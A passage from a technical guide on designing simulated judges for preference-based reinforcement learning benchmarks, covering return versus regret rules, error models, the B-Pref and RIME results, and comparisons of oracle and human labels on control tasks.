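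If the baselines do too well, changing the desired behaviour may be better than changing the learner. Shin and colleagues built a task in which the data show a simulated robot moving between random points, but the preferences favour circling a maze counter-clockwise. Nothing in the environment suggests circling, so the learner has to get that information from the comparisons. On cart-pole, an oracle could prefer that the agent balance the pole with the cart a metre left of centre. A constant reward would teach the agent to balance the pole but not where to keep the cart, and the experimenter could score the two separately.

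### Segments that end in a promising state

Cutting trajectories into segments of equal length usually hides the episode length from the judge, but it exposes another weakness of the return rule. The rule adds up the rewards within the segment and doesn't account for the state the agent ends in.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a car near a brick wall. In one segment, the car speeds towards the wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers a segment's return, so the return rule ranks the segment with the imminent crash higher.

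They discuss two rules that take the end state into account. Let V*(s) be the return that an optimal policy would earn from state s onwards. The first, the expected-return rule, scores a segment by its return plus V* of its last state. The other uses regret, the return that the agent gave up through its own choices. If actions have no random effects, this is

regret = V*(s_start) − (R + V*(s_end)),

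where R is the segment's return, and the segment with the lower regret wins. The following 10-step segments come from a task with a reward of −1 per step, like the acrobot, so V* is minus the number of steps that an optimal policy would still need:

| Segment | Steps needed at start | Steps needed at end | Return | Return plus end value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | −10 | −60 | 0 |
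| B | 60 | 65 | −10 | −75 | 15 |
| C | 200 | 190 | −10 | −200 | 0 |

The return rule ranks all three segments equally, although the agent in segment B has moved away from the goal. Adding the end value ranks A first and C last, which penalises C for starting far from the goal. Regret ranks A and C equally, since neither agent wasted a step, and places B below both.

The choice of rule can affect how quickly a learner succeeds, even when a program generates all the preferences. On the 100 random grid worlds, Knox and colleagues paired each rule with a learner that assumed it. With 30 preferences over segments of three steps, the regret pair reached near-optimal performance in 83 worlds and the return pair in 73. With 3,000 preferences, the figures were 96 and 91. These results don't establish whether people judge segments by return or by regret. Unlike the return rule, the regret rule also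 requires V*. Planning can compute V* exactly on a gridworld, but on the pendulum or acrobot an experimenter would have to estimate it with a well-trained agent.

Knowing V* is similar to knowing a good policy, which the closeness rule also requires, but the two rules use this knowledge differently. The closeness rule ranked the mirror-image swing below a motionless acrobot, yet that swing has no regret if the target policy is optimal, because it reaches the goal as fast as the target policy does.

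Comparing whole trajectories avoids the problem if they start in the same state and run until a terminal state. Regret and return then give the same ranking, provided transitions are not random. Trajectories that stop at the horizon can still be misranked. In the 50-step bicycle task, a bicycle that starts one degree off vertical and gets no correction has an average tilt of 1.2 degrees when the episode stops. The return rule ranks it above a bicycle that a working controller keeps upright with an average tilt of 1.5 degrees, although the uncorrected bicycle will fall about a second later. Adding an end value based on V* would barely lower the uncorrected bicycle's score, because a good controller could still save a bicycle tilted 1.6 degrees. A longer episode is needed to reveal that the policy is at fault.

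## Adding errors, ties and skipped answers

Human judges sometimes pick the worse trajectory, see no difference or decline to answer. An experimenter can imitate this by adding noise to one of the error-free rules. The main choice is whether to give every comparison the same chance of a wrong answer or to give close comparisons a higher chance.

### Three formulas for errors on close comparisons

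Let z be the true utility of τ₁ minus that of τ₂, for example the difference between their returns. Three common formulas turn this gap into the probability that the judge prefers τ₁:

Gaussian: Φ(z/σ)

Logistic: 1 / (1 + exp(−βz))

Ridge: 0 if z < −δ, (δ + z)/(2δ) if −δ ≤ z ≤ δ, and 1 if z > δ

Wilson and colleagues used the Gaussian formula but replaced the return with closeness to their target policy. The logistic formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a steepness factor β, called the rationality constant. At β = 0 the judge chooses at random, and its error rate falls toward zero as β grows.

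Akrour and colleagues introduced the ridge formula, in which the judge errs only if the utility gap is smaller than δ. This threshold is easy to interpret because it has the same units as the utility. Their conference poster gives the formula's middle case as (1 + z)/2, which joins up with the other two cases only when δ is 1, so a replication should use the paper's version.

A learner that assumes a fixed δ has a weakness. If the judge makes one mistake on a gap larger than δ, the true weights have probability 0 and the learner can never recover them. Akrour and colleagues therefore let δ vary uniformly between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over δ gives the probability of a correct answer for a gap z between 0 and M:

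1/2 + (z / 2M)(1 + ln(M/z)).

The judge is right 76% of the time when the gap is a fifth of M, and 99% of the time when it is four fifths of M. A mistake on a gap larger than M still rules out the true weights.

### The same constant on different tasks

With σ, β and δ all set to 1, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on the units of the task:

| Gap | Gaussian | Logistic | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
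| 0.1 | 54.0% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 73.1% | 100% |
| 30 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |

Two gridworld trajectories could be separated by a gap of 0.1, and at β = 1 the logistic judge would be little better than a coin toss. On the acrobot, a gap of 30 steps is ordinary, and the same judge would make about one error in ten trillion answers. Two papers that both report β = 1 may therefore have tested judges with very different error rates.

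Even on a single task, the constant β is hard to interpret without the scale of the utility. When the 2014 bicycle utility is summed over 50 steps without a fall, the best and worst possible rides differ by 2.2. At β = 1, the judge ranks even these two in the wrong order 10% of the time. If the experimenter averages the utility over the steps instead, the difference falls to 0.044 and the error rate rises to 49%.

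To set the constant, the experimenter can choose an error rate for a typical gap g. A 10% error rate requires β = 2.2/g, σ = 0.78g or δ = 1.25g. For a gap of 30 steps, β is 0.073, and for a gap of 0.1 it is 22. If all three judges err 10% of the time at 30 steps, they behave similarly on closer comparisons, erring 45% or 46% of the time at 3 steps. They differ more in relative terms at 60 steps, where the logistic judge errs 1.2% of the time, the Gaussian judge 0.5% and the ridge judge never.

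A better method is to calibrate β on a whole set of pairs, choosing the value at which the average of 1/(1 + exp(β|z|)) equals the target error rate. For four acrobot pairs with gaps of 5, 20, 30 and 100 steps, β = 0.14 gives an average error rate of 10%. The judge errs 33% of the time on the pair with a 5-step gap and less than once in a million answers on the pair with a 100-step gap.

The experimenter should calibrate the judge's error rate on a set of pairs drawn from a mixture of random, partly trained and good policies, and should choose this set before comparing learners. Recalibrating for each learner would penalise one that selects clearer comparisons, because the experimenter would have to make the judge less reliable to keep the error rate constant.

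Calibration by normalised return instead divides every gap by the difference between the average returns of a good policy and a random one. Suppose these returns are −100 and −500 on the acrobot. A gap of 30 steps is then 7.5% of the difference, and a constant of 29 gives a 10% error rate at that gap. On the gridworld, where the returns are roughly 285 and 45, the same constant gives a 10% error rate at a gap of 18.

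This method makes a given relative difference equally hard to judge on every task, but the overall error rate can still vary between tasks, because close pairs are more common on some than on others. A target error rate is therefore better for testing how many wrong answers a learner can tolerate. With either method, the report should state the constant, the scale of the gap and the share of answers that were actually wrong.

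### One pair through six simulated judges

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated judges, called teachers. The Oracle makes no errors, and each of the other five changes one aspect of the answers.

Two 10-step segments on the gridworld illustrate how they differ. In segment A, the agent spends six steps on the best square, worth 1, and then four on a neighbouring square worth 0.5, for a return of 8.0. In segment B, it spends five steps on the neighbouring square and then five on the best square, for a return of 7.5.

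| Judge | Rule and setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Higher return | A |
| Stoc | Logistic errors, β = 1 | A with probability 62% |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers | A with probability 90% |
| Myopic | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every later step in the segment | B, by 5.30 to 4.79 |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold | Tie, if the threshold is 0.8 |
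| Skip | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold | A, if the threshold is 0.8 |

The threshold for Equal and Skip changes during training. It is

0.1 × (H/T) × R_avg,

where H is the segment length, T the episode length and R_avg the average return of the current policy. With 300-step episodes and an average return of 240, it is 0.8. Earlier in training, when the average return might be 60, it is 0.2 and Equal prefers A. Skip becomes stricter in the same way. If the agent spends all of both segments on squares worth 1/16, both returns are 0.625, so Skip answers the query at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

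The paper's appendix lists an error rate of 0 for the Mistake judge, but its main text and the *B-Pref* code repository give 0.1, so the 0 is almost certainly a misprint.

The published procedure also needs changes for classic control. It skips a query if the higher return is below the skip threshold, which is 0 for Oracle. All returns on the acrobot are negative, so, taken literally, this rule would make even Oracle skip every query. With an average return of −500, Equal's threshold for 10-step segments is −1, so it would never declare a tie, because an absolute difference is never negative. Fixed thresholds in the task's own units, such as a tie for finishing within 10 steps of each other, avoid both problems.

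The published error-free rule prefers the first segment if its return is higher and the second otherwise, so an exact tie always goes to the second. This rarely matters with continuous rewards, but on the acrobot every pair of failures would tie, and the learner would receive an arbitrary preference for the second trajectory each time.

Myopic was designed for short segments. In a 50-step segment, the last 10 steps carry 65% of the total weight. On whole acrobot trajectories, the weighted returns for finishing at step 450 and step 480 differ by only about 10⁻²⁰, which is lost to rounding in double-precision arithmetic. To keep 65% of the weight on the last fifth of a 300-step trajectory, the weighting factor would need to be about 0.983 instead of 0.9.

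### What the benchmark found

Lee and colleagues used two simulated walking tasks and two robot arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They compared PEBBLE, which explores before its first query and reuses old experience, with PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. Each result is the average of the middle half of the scores from ten runs.

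PEBBLE did better than the other learner in most environments. Both performed fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Training on softened labels, a common defence against wrong answers, barely helped PEBBLE with Mistake. The paper doesn't give the share of wrong answers that Stoc produced on each task, so its results don't show whether a task was sensitive to errors or had more of them.

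On the four-legged walking task, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle. Unlike the 2016 learner, this one learns from ties, because it represents a tie as a 50% preference for each side, which pushes the two learned utilities together. On the same task, choosing comparisons by the learner's uncertainty produced more ties than other selection methods but still led to higher returns.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later ran PEBBLE with the same judges and found a similar pattern. On the four-legged task, its average return was 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. This is weak support, because there were only five runs and the standard deviation for Oracle was 194. On the button task, PEBBLE succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with each of these four judges, so the results could not show a difference between them.

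### When the learner affects the judge's errors

The 2014 gridworld experiment suggests that the learner can influence how often the judge is wrong, which a fixed error rate does not allow for. Akrour and colleagues separately varied the simulated judge's true value of M and the value the learner assumed, using 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The learner's value was never lower than the judge's, so the learner sometimes underestimated the judge's competence but never overestimated it.

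The policy's performance depended mainly on the judge's true competence. But however competent the judge was, it made more errors when the learner underestimated it. The researchers call this unexpected. They explain that a learner that treats the answers as reliable improves faster, so it soon shows the judge trajectories that are easier to compare. A learner that underestimates the judge keeps showing it poor trajectories, which are harder to compare, so the judge keeps making mistakes.

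Under the formula, a judge with M = 0.25 errs 1.1% of the time on a gap of 0.2. A learner that assumes M = 1 calculates an error rate of 24% for the same gap and therefore learns much less from the answer. If the gap between its next trajectories is only 0.05, the judge does err 24% of the time.

The Mistake judge would err 10% of the time on both gaps. With such a judge, a learner can't reduce errors by choosing clearer comparisons. A wrong assumption about the judge can slow learning, but it can't make the judge's later answers less accurate. A benchmark with only this kind of noise therefore doesn't measure the full value of a good selection rule.

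The evidence for the feedback effect is suggestive. The paper plots the error rates over 21 runs without giving numerical values, and it doesn't report the gaps, which would test the explanation directly. The scale of the utility is also unclear. With undiscounted returns in the tens or hundreds, a threshold of 1 would rarely cause an error, so the experiment probably used smaller units.

The same paper notes that a judge can also err late in training because all the trajectories are good, although in this experiment the beginning was harder. *Interactive Robot Education*, an earlier paper from the same group, adds that a judge can err early because they lack interest when both behaviours are equally unsatisfactory.

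### Filtering out wrong answers

RIME is a version of PEBBLE that tries to detect wrong answers. It discards answers to which the reward model gives too low a probability, but if the probability is below 0.1%, it reverses the answer and trains on that instead. The cutoff for discarding answers is lenient at first and tightens over time. RIME also trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward before the first query, so that the model doesn't start from random values.

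Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six walking, running and robot-arm tasks with random reversals at five rates up to 30%. At 30%, RIME reached a return of 741 on the two-legged walking task, compared with 431 for PEBBLE. It hammered in a nail-like screw in 58.5% of attempts, compared with 8.6% for PEBBLE. On the running task, however, the averages over all five error rates were almost identical, at 602 for RIME and 605 for PEBBLE.

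The main learning curves understate the damage from errors, because the researchers doubled the number of answers on most tasks once the error rate reached 20%. In a separate experiment that kept the number fixed at 500, RIME's return on the two-legged walking task fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the answers at 30% raised the return to 741.

These results may not carry over to a classic control test with 26 answers. The smallest budget in the simulated experiments was 500, and a filter can only identify wrong answers if the reward model is fairly accurate. With a poor model, a correct answer can look wrong. On the gridworld, a learner that wrongly ranks square Y above X needs an answer that contradicts its reward model to correct the mistake, and a filter might discard or reverse that answer.

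Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that real errors may differ from simulated ones. When five students without robotics training judged attempted backflips, nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a hand-written reward.

### Errors tied to features of the trajectory

Li, Kethireddy and Das test this concern in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They make the chance of a reversal depend on features of the trajectories, such as their similarity or how much torque the agent uses. In margin-dependent noise, the judge reverses the answers for pairs whose learned returns are closest. Hybrid versions combine margin-dependent noise with similarity or torque.

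The researchers ran RIME on three walking and running tasks, with eight kinds of structured noise and five runs per setting. They counted how often structured noise led to a lower average return than the same share of random reversals:

| Share of reversed answers | Settings in which structured noise was worse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 24 |
| 20% | 11 of 24 |
| 30% | 18 of 24 |
| 40% | 16 of 24 |

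Some differences were large. On the running task at a 40% error rate, RIME's return was 309 with random reversals and 2 with margin-dependent noise. But on the two-legged walking task at 30%, margin-dependent noise did less harm, with a return of 498 compared with 363 for random reversals. The counts also include small differences between averages that vary widely from run to run. For one hybrid, the researchers tried several mixing weights and chose one separately for each task and error rate, which may exaggerate the harm.

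Margin-dependent noise is also harsher than ordinary uncertainty. A judge who can't tell two trajectories apart should be wrong about half the time, as in the Gaussian, logistic and ridge formulas. With margin-dependent noise, the judge is wrong every time on the selected pairs, which teaches the learner a consistent but false ranking. The judge's errors also depend on the learner's current beliefs, which a human judge doesn't know. This noise is therefore useful as a stress test but is a poor default model of a person.

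The torque-based formula needs correction before anyone reuses it. The paper assumes that swapping the two trajectories leaves the chance of a reversal unchanged, but under the printed formula the swap can change it from one third to two thirds.

On cart-pole, the judge was an AI model comparing images. The smallest model gave wrong answers 45.8% of the time, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under random reversals at the same rate. The researchers attribute this to the model's errors being mostly on similar images, where a wrong answer does little damage to the learned reward. The larger models led to lower returns than random reversals did. One was wrong 7.0% of the time and led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for random reversals. The largest was wrong 0.8% of the time and led to a return of −46, compared with −23. The larger models had only one run each,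 which is too few to establish which kind of error is worse.

### Noise settings for a classic control test

The first test should use an error-free judge that reports exact ties, because if a learner fails with that judge, noise isn't the cause. The main noisy condition should use logistic errors, calibrated to error rates of about 10% and 30% on the fixed set of pairs. A good selection rule can then gain an advantage by finding clearer comparisons. The ridge formula is a reasonable alternative if the experimenter can specify a gap at which the judge should never be wrong.

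The benchmark should test random reversals as a separate condition, at the error rate observed with the logistic judge. A learner that does much worse with random reversals than with the logistic judge is probably sensitive to mistakes on wide gaps. On cart-pole, for example, a first answer that favours the shorter episode can give the learner the wrong sign. Noise had no effect in the 2014 cart-pole experiment, but its ridge judge could never err on a sufficiently wide gap.

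A 10% reversal rate is a less demanding test when the query budget is small. A learner that needs only five answers, as on the bicycle task, receives no wrong answers in 59% of runs, so the median result may come from a run without errors. At a 30% rate, only 17% of such runs have no errors, which makes the higher rate more informative for small budgets. With 26 answers, 94% of runs contain at least one error even at the 10% rate.

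The acrobot task is well suited to testing ties and skips separately. If neither agent reaches the target, one judge can declare a tie and another can decline to answer. Only the tie can give the learner information, but both should count towards the query budget because a human judge would spend time watching the trajectories either way. Testing a myopic judge is less important and makes sense mainly for segments or with a rescaled discount factor.

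For learners that assume a particular noise level, the experimenter should also test an assumed β of half and twice the judge's true value. Doubling β covers the case the 2014 experiment left out, in which the learner overestimates the judge's reliability and a single wrong answer can pull its reward estimate far from the true reward.

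## Checking the oracle against human judgements

Error rates of 10% and 30% are guesses about human error unless an oracle's answers are compared with people's. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison with a large crowd, though on harder tasks than those of classic control.

### Fifty people per pair

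Metcalf and colleagues used three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels, one on oracle labels and one directly on the task's reward. The oracle preferred the segment with the higher return. The two preference-based policies each received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds of 100. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued without new labels until step 500,000.

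Fifty people judged each pair. They could pick either segment, call the two equally good or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. The 2,033 participants gave about 280,000 answers, an average of 138 each.

The scores below are returns relative to those of the policy trained directly on the reward, so 1 means equally good:

| Steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
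| Up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Until the last round, the policies performed almost equally well whether people or the oracle had labelled the pairs. Afterwards, the policies trained on the oracle's labels did better on every task. The gap was widest on standing, where the policy trained on human labels hardly improved.

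Human labels did better at the start. Before the first round, the policies had no information about their tasks, so people and the oracle could judge the same pairs for all three tasks. After one round of labels and 20,000 more steps, the scores with human and oracle labels were 0.66 and 0.54 on standing, 0.87 and 0.69 on walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 on running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. People often called two flailing bodies equal, while the oracle always preferred one. In *B-Pref*, a judge that declared ties beat an error-free one, which fits this explanation. But the first-round averages have no measure of spread, so the small difference on running may be chance.

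In that round, the human majority matched the oracle on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The oracle never declared a tie, so every human tie counts as a mismatch, and agreement was higher on pairs where people had a preference. Running had the lowest agreement but also the smallest difference in score, so two judges can disagree often and still produce similar policies.

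### Mistakes or a different standard

Metcalf and colleagues interpret the late gap as a sign that people struggle to compare behaviours once they all resemble the goal. Rising agreement between people complicates this interpretation. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. People who can't see a difference should split their votes or declare ties, but these people increasingly chose the same segment. The researchers themselves suggest elsewhere in the paper that choosing became easier as training went on.

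Over the whole of training, people matched the oracle least on the standing task, even though by the eighth round they agreed strongly with each other on most pairs. They seem to have shared a standard that differs from the reward, rather than to have been confused.

If so, the final scores are partly biased against the human labels, because they are calculated with the same reward that the oracle uses. A policy that people like can still score badly. For instance, the walking policy trained on human labels learned something closer to a run, with both feet off the ground at once. The researchers don't report asking people to compare the finished policies, which would have shown whether people preferred the ones trained on the oracle's labels.

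Metcalf and colleagues also tried training only on the 100 pairs that people agreed on most in the first round. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.55 on standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 on walking, but raised it slightly on running. Pairs that people disagree on are therefore worth keeping.

They conclude that oracles are good enough for developing methods and testing their components, and that results obtained with oracles probably carry over to people until the final round of feedback. This conclusion is reasonable for testing whether a learner works at all, but it gives weaker support for ranking learners, because the experiment compared judges and used only one preference-learning method.

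*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares several methods using both scripted and human labels. Its own method and one existing method performed about as well with scripted labels as with human ones, but another did much worse with scripted labels. The new method had the best average with both kinds of label, but the gaps between methods changed, so the ranking could also change when methods perform more similarly.

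### Return or regret

If people share a standard that differs from the return, it may be regret, the return an agent gives up through its own choices. Knox and colleagues argue that regret explains people's answers better than return does. In its general form, which also covers actions with random effects, the regret of a segment σ is

regret(σ) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

where V* is again the value of a state under an optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) is that value if the agent first takes action a. Each term is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. Regret with its sign reversed then takes the place of utility in the Bradley-Terry formula.

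To test this, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on a 10-by-10 gridworld. A delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost 1 or 2. The researchers first taught people these rewards as dollar amounts and let them drive the van. They then measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
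|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is the exponential of minus the loss. Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts a single answer with much confidence.

Another of their tests used only pairs with the same difference in return. People's answers still correlated with how much V* had changed between the start and end of each segment. This is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads, which the return rule leaves out, but it doesn't show that they compute regret.

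The difference also affected learning. With small sets of human preferences, the learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often than the learner that assumed return. With about 180 or more preferences, both always found one. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the return learner's results, and without that part it did worse than a random policy.

Knox and colleagues also argue that regret would be the better rule even if people had to be taught it, because it gives the learner more information. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. An error-free judge who uses the return reveals only how the outcomes rank, and the ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then lose on average. A judge who uses regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it loses,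 and the safe action when the prize is 9. On the gridworld where moves fail half of the time, such a judge would not blame the agent for a failed move in the right direction.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) objects that the regret model requires the judge to understand the environment. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The judge wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the agent out on the right, so the judge prefers a move to the left. A learner that has a more accurate model of the grid, and assumes the judge has it too, infers that the left edge itself is valuable.

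Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return, which works like the expected-return rule but replaces V* with V, the judge's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits the reward and V separately, so the mistaken belief about the left edge affects V but not the reward. They support this with a theorem and simulations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score in a logistic formula.

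The objection matters for swing-up tasks. Someone who doesn't realise that the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly may mark down a backward swing that an expert would recognise as necessary.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later found that the rule people use to choose between segments depends partly on the experiment. They showed some people the return of each segment and others its regret, without telling them to use it, and answers shifted towards the choices that number favoured. Teaching people to calculate one of the two had a similar effect. When people then moved to an unfamiliar gridworld, training on return still influenced their answers but training on regret did not, possibly because the harder calculation had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted answers in some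 settings. An oracle therefore represents people who answered a particular question after particular instructions.

People may also give some moments more weight than others, which neither return nor regret allows for. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner estimate a weight for each moment of a segment and a reward that can depend on earlier events. On four datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, this learner averaged 49 with human labels. A learner using the usual sum of per-step rewards averaged 20 with the same labels, and one trained on the task's own reward averaged 59. Some of the gain may come from the more powerful network, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people judge segments.

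### Human and model labels on small tasks

Among the small tasks, gridworlds and mazes have the most human data. Besides the delivery dataset, *MENTOR* (2024) describes a labelling interface with a key for ties, used for a small navigation task called Four Rooms. Shin and colleagues asked six people to answer 100 random queries each on two mazes. On one maze, the best version of the learner scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. On the other, all six people taught the agent to circle counter-clockwise.

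In *Interactive Robot Education*, a real robot had the similarly simple task of approaching another robot, with 16 states and five actions. The researchers judged its attempts themselves, and all five runs produced a successful policy after five answers. In one run, the judge's third answer was a mistake that made "nothing in sight" the most valuable state, but the learner recovered one answer later. Akrour and colleagues expect most mistakes to come early, when every attempt is poor. Metcalf and colleagues expect the opposite, and neither experiment is close enough to classic control to show which view holds for those tasks.

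Programs answered every query in the experiments of Wilson, Akrour and Wirth on cart-pole, the pendulum, the acrobot and the bicycle, so these experiments provide no human labels. Anyone planning to collect labels on these tasks should first check whether a dataset already exists.

AI models have judged some of these tasks, as in the cart-pole experiment of Li, Kethireddy and Das. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to produce rewards. On cart-pole, the reward was highest with the pole upright. On mountain car, the reward gave poor guidance towards the goal until the researchers made the scene look more realistic. Agents then succeeded every time on both tasks with most settings. An oracle could turn these rewards into comparisons by adding them up and comparing the totals.

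*VLM-AR3L* (2026) tests several models on 100 image pairs per task, in environments that range from Gym to Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, so its error rate could approach 30%. The answers counted as correct were generated labels, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people.

Swing-up is hard to judge from single images because a pendulum balanced at the top, which has solved the task, looks the same as one spinning past it. *VLP* (2025) compares videos instead, though for robot manipulation tasks. A model that judges the pendulum or acrobot should also receive video or several consecutive frames.

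### Testing an oracle on 120 pairs

Researchers still tend to use human labels as an extra check. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, relies entirely on an oracle for its main experiments and uses an existing set of crowd labels as a further test. A benchmark author can run a smaller check before the main experiment.

The author saves trajectories from every learner in the comparison when its policy is untrained, partly trained and fully trained, and draws 40 pairs from each stage. Five people judge each pair, choosing from the same four answers that Metcalf and colleagues offered. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the clips from two learners so that labellers didn't know which learner had produced them, which is useful here too. The instructions should describe the goal but not the oracle's formula, and the author should publish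 them with the results.

This gives 600 answers. A pair of 60-step pendulum trajectories takes six seconds to watch, while a pair of failed acrobot trajectories takes 50 seconds, so the acrobot version could take more than eight hours to watch.

The following counts for the pendulum are invented:

| Stage | Same choice as oracle | Opposite choice | Equal | Can't tell | Pairs on which all five people contradict the oracle |
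|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 105 | 45 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Middle | 153 | 17 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Late | 112 | 48 | 34 | 6 | 8 |

Among answers that express a preference, people contradict the oracle 30% of the time early, 10% in the middle and 30% late. The last column shows that the early and late disagreements have different causes. If people answer independently and each is at least as likely to side with the oracle as against it, all five should be expected to contradict it on at most 1 pair in 32. That is about one of the 40 pairs, as in the early stage. The late stage has eight, which is far too many, so people must be applying a different rule there.

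Random errors can't reproduce such a rule, so the author should watch those eight pairs before adding noise. Suppose that in each pair the oracle prefers a pendulum that reached the top early but was tipping over when the clip ended, while people prefer one that arrived later and stayed up. Adding the value of the final state to the oracle's score might fix this. If the new oracle agrees with people on those eight pairs and answers as before on all others, late contradictions fall from 48 to 8 out of 160, or 5%. The author should confirm the improvement on new pairs, because the change was based on the old ones.

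The remaining errors determine the steepness β of the logistic formula. For an error rate e at a gap g in the oracle's score,

β = ln((1 − e)/e) / g.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that all pairs in a stage have the same gap, which is 40 early, 110 in the middle and 60 late. The resulting values of β are 0.021, 0.020 and 0.049. A single β of 0.02 fits the first two stages but predicts a 23% error rate in the last, where people were wrong only 5% of the time. The author could set β to 0.05 when both pendulums reach the top and to 0.02 otherwise. Tying β to the trajectories, not the training step, ensures that fast and slow learners get labels from the same oracle. With real data, the author would fit β to the individual gaps.

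People called 20% of early comparisons equal and couldn't judge another 5%, so the oracle's thresholds for ties and skipped answers should produce roughly those shares on early pairs.

These are all error rates for individuals. If five people each independently err 30% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time. An oracle that represents a majority vote should use the lower rate.

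The estimates are rough because five answers about the same pair are not fully independent. For the early rate of 30%, the standard error is between about 4 percentage points (treating every answer as independent) and 7 (treating each of the 40 pairs as one observation). The check can usually distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 30%, but not 5% from 10%.

The same answers can help set the β that the learner assumes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), estimated β by asking people to judge according to four rewards the researchers already knew, with five queries for each. In their simulated gridworlds, a fitted β led to much better results than the default of 1 when the judge was very unreliable.

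Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side. If the judge gives a wrong answer at a gap of 3, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives that answer a probability of 4.7% under the true reward. A learner that assumes β = 2 gives it only 0.25%, which nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake.

This advice may not hold for a learner that chooses its own comparisons. In Akrour and colleagues' gridworld experiment, underestimating the judge led the learner to request harder comparisons, which caused more mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues selected queries at random in the experiments behind their advice, so this effect could not appear.

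## Running the comparison and reading published results

Once an oracle's answers look reasonable, the experimenter can use it to compare learning algorithms. The order of decisions matters, because a choice made after seeing results can favour one algorithm:

1. State the claim and the result that would count against it.
2. Choose tasks whose difficulty bears on the claim.
3. Record each task's version, starting states, horizon and terminal states.
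4. Fix the oracle's rule and its errors.
5. Set the query budget and decide what counts towards it.
6. Choose the baselines.
7. Tune every algorithm with the same effort.
8. Run the final test with new random seeds.
9. Report every run, including failures.

To guide these choices, the claim being tested has to be more specific than "Algorithm A is better than B." For example, "With 30 comparisons, A beats B on tasks where random behaviour rarely succeeds" can be tested on the acrobot but not on the bicycle, where almost any choice of comparisons works.

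The baselines should include the constant rewards and coin-toss answers described earlier. Algorithms should also share every component except those the claim is about. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave both preference learners the same unsupervised exploration phase and the same rule for selecting comparisons. They also gave the ordinary reinforcement learning baselines that exploration phase.

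### What a comparison costs

The budget should count every question asked, including those that end in a tie. At the 2% success rate assumed earlier for the acrobot, the first 25 or so questions would count as one in a paper that leaves out ties.

Each question also requires simulated steps. In 2016, Wirth and colleagues collected ten trajectories per iteration, so one comparison took 500 steps on the bicycle and up to 5,000 on the acrobot. The learner reused all of these transitions, including those from trajectories the judge never saw.

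Other algorithms search much longer between questions. Akrour and colleagues restarted their search for the next demonstration ten times, with up to nine policy optimisations per restart, so one comparison could require about 90 optimisations. On the bicycle task, each optimisation tested many controllers in the simulator, but they don't report how many steps this took.

The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues describes a trade-off between the number of human comparisons and the number of trajectories. Optimising the policy fully before each request for a comparison reduces the comparisons needed, but it can waste trajectories because early utility estimates are poor. Asking sooner wastes fewer trajectories but takes more comparisons. Trajectories are usually easier to obtain than human comparisons, so it often makes sense to save comparisons, but results should report both quantities. Plotting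 the same runs once against comparisons and once against simulated steps is enough.

### Which pairs the judge sees

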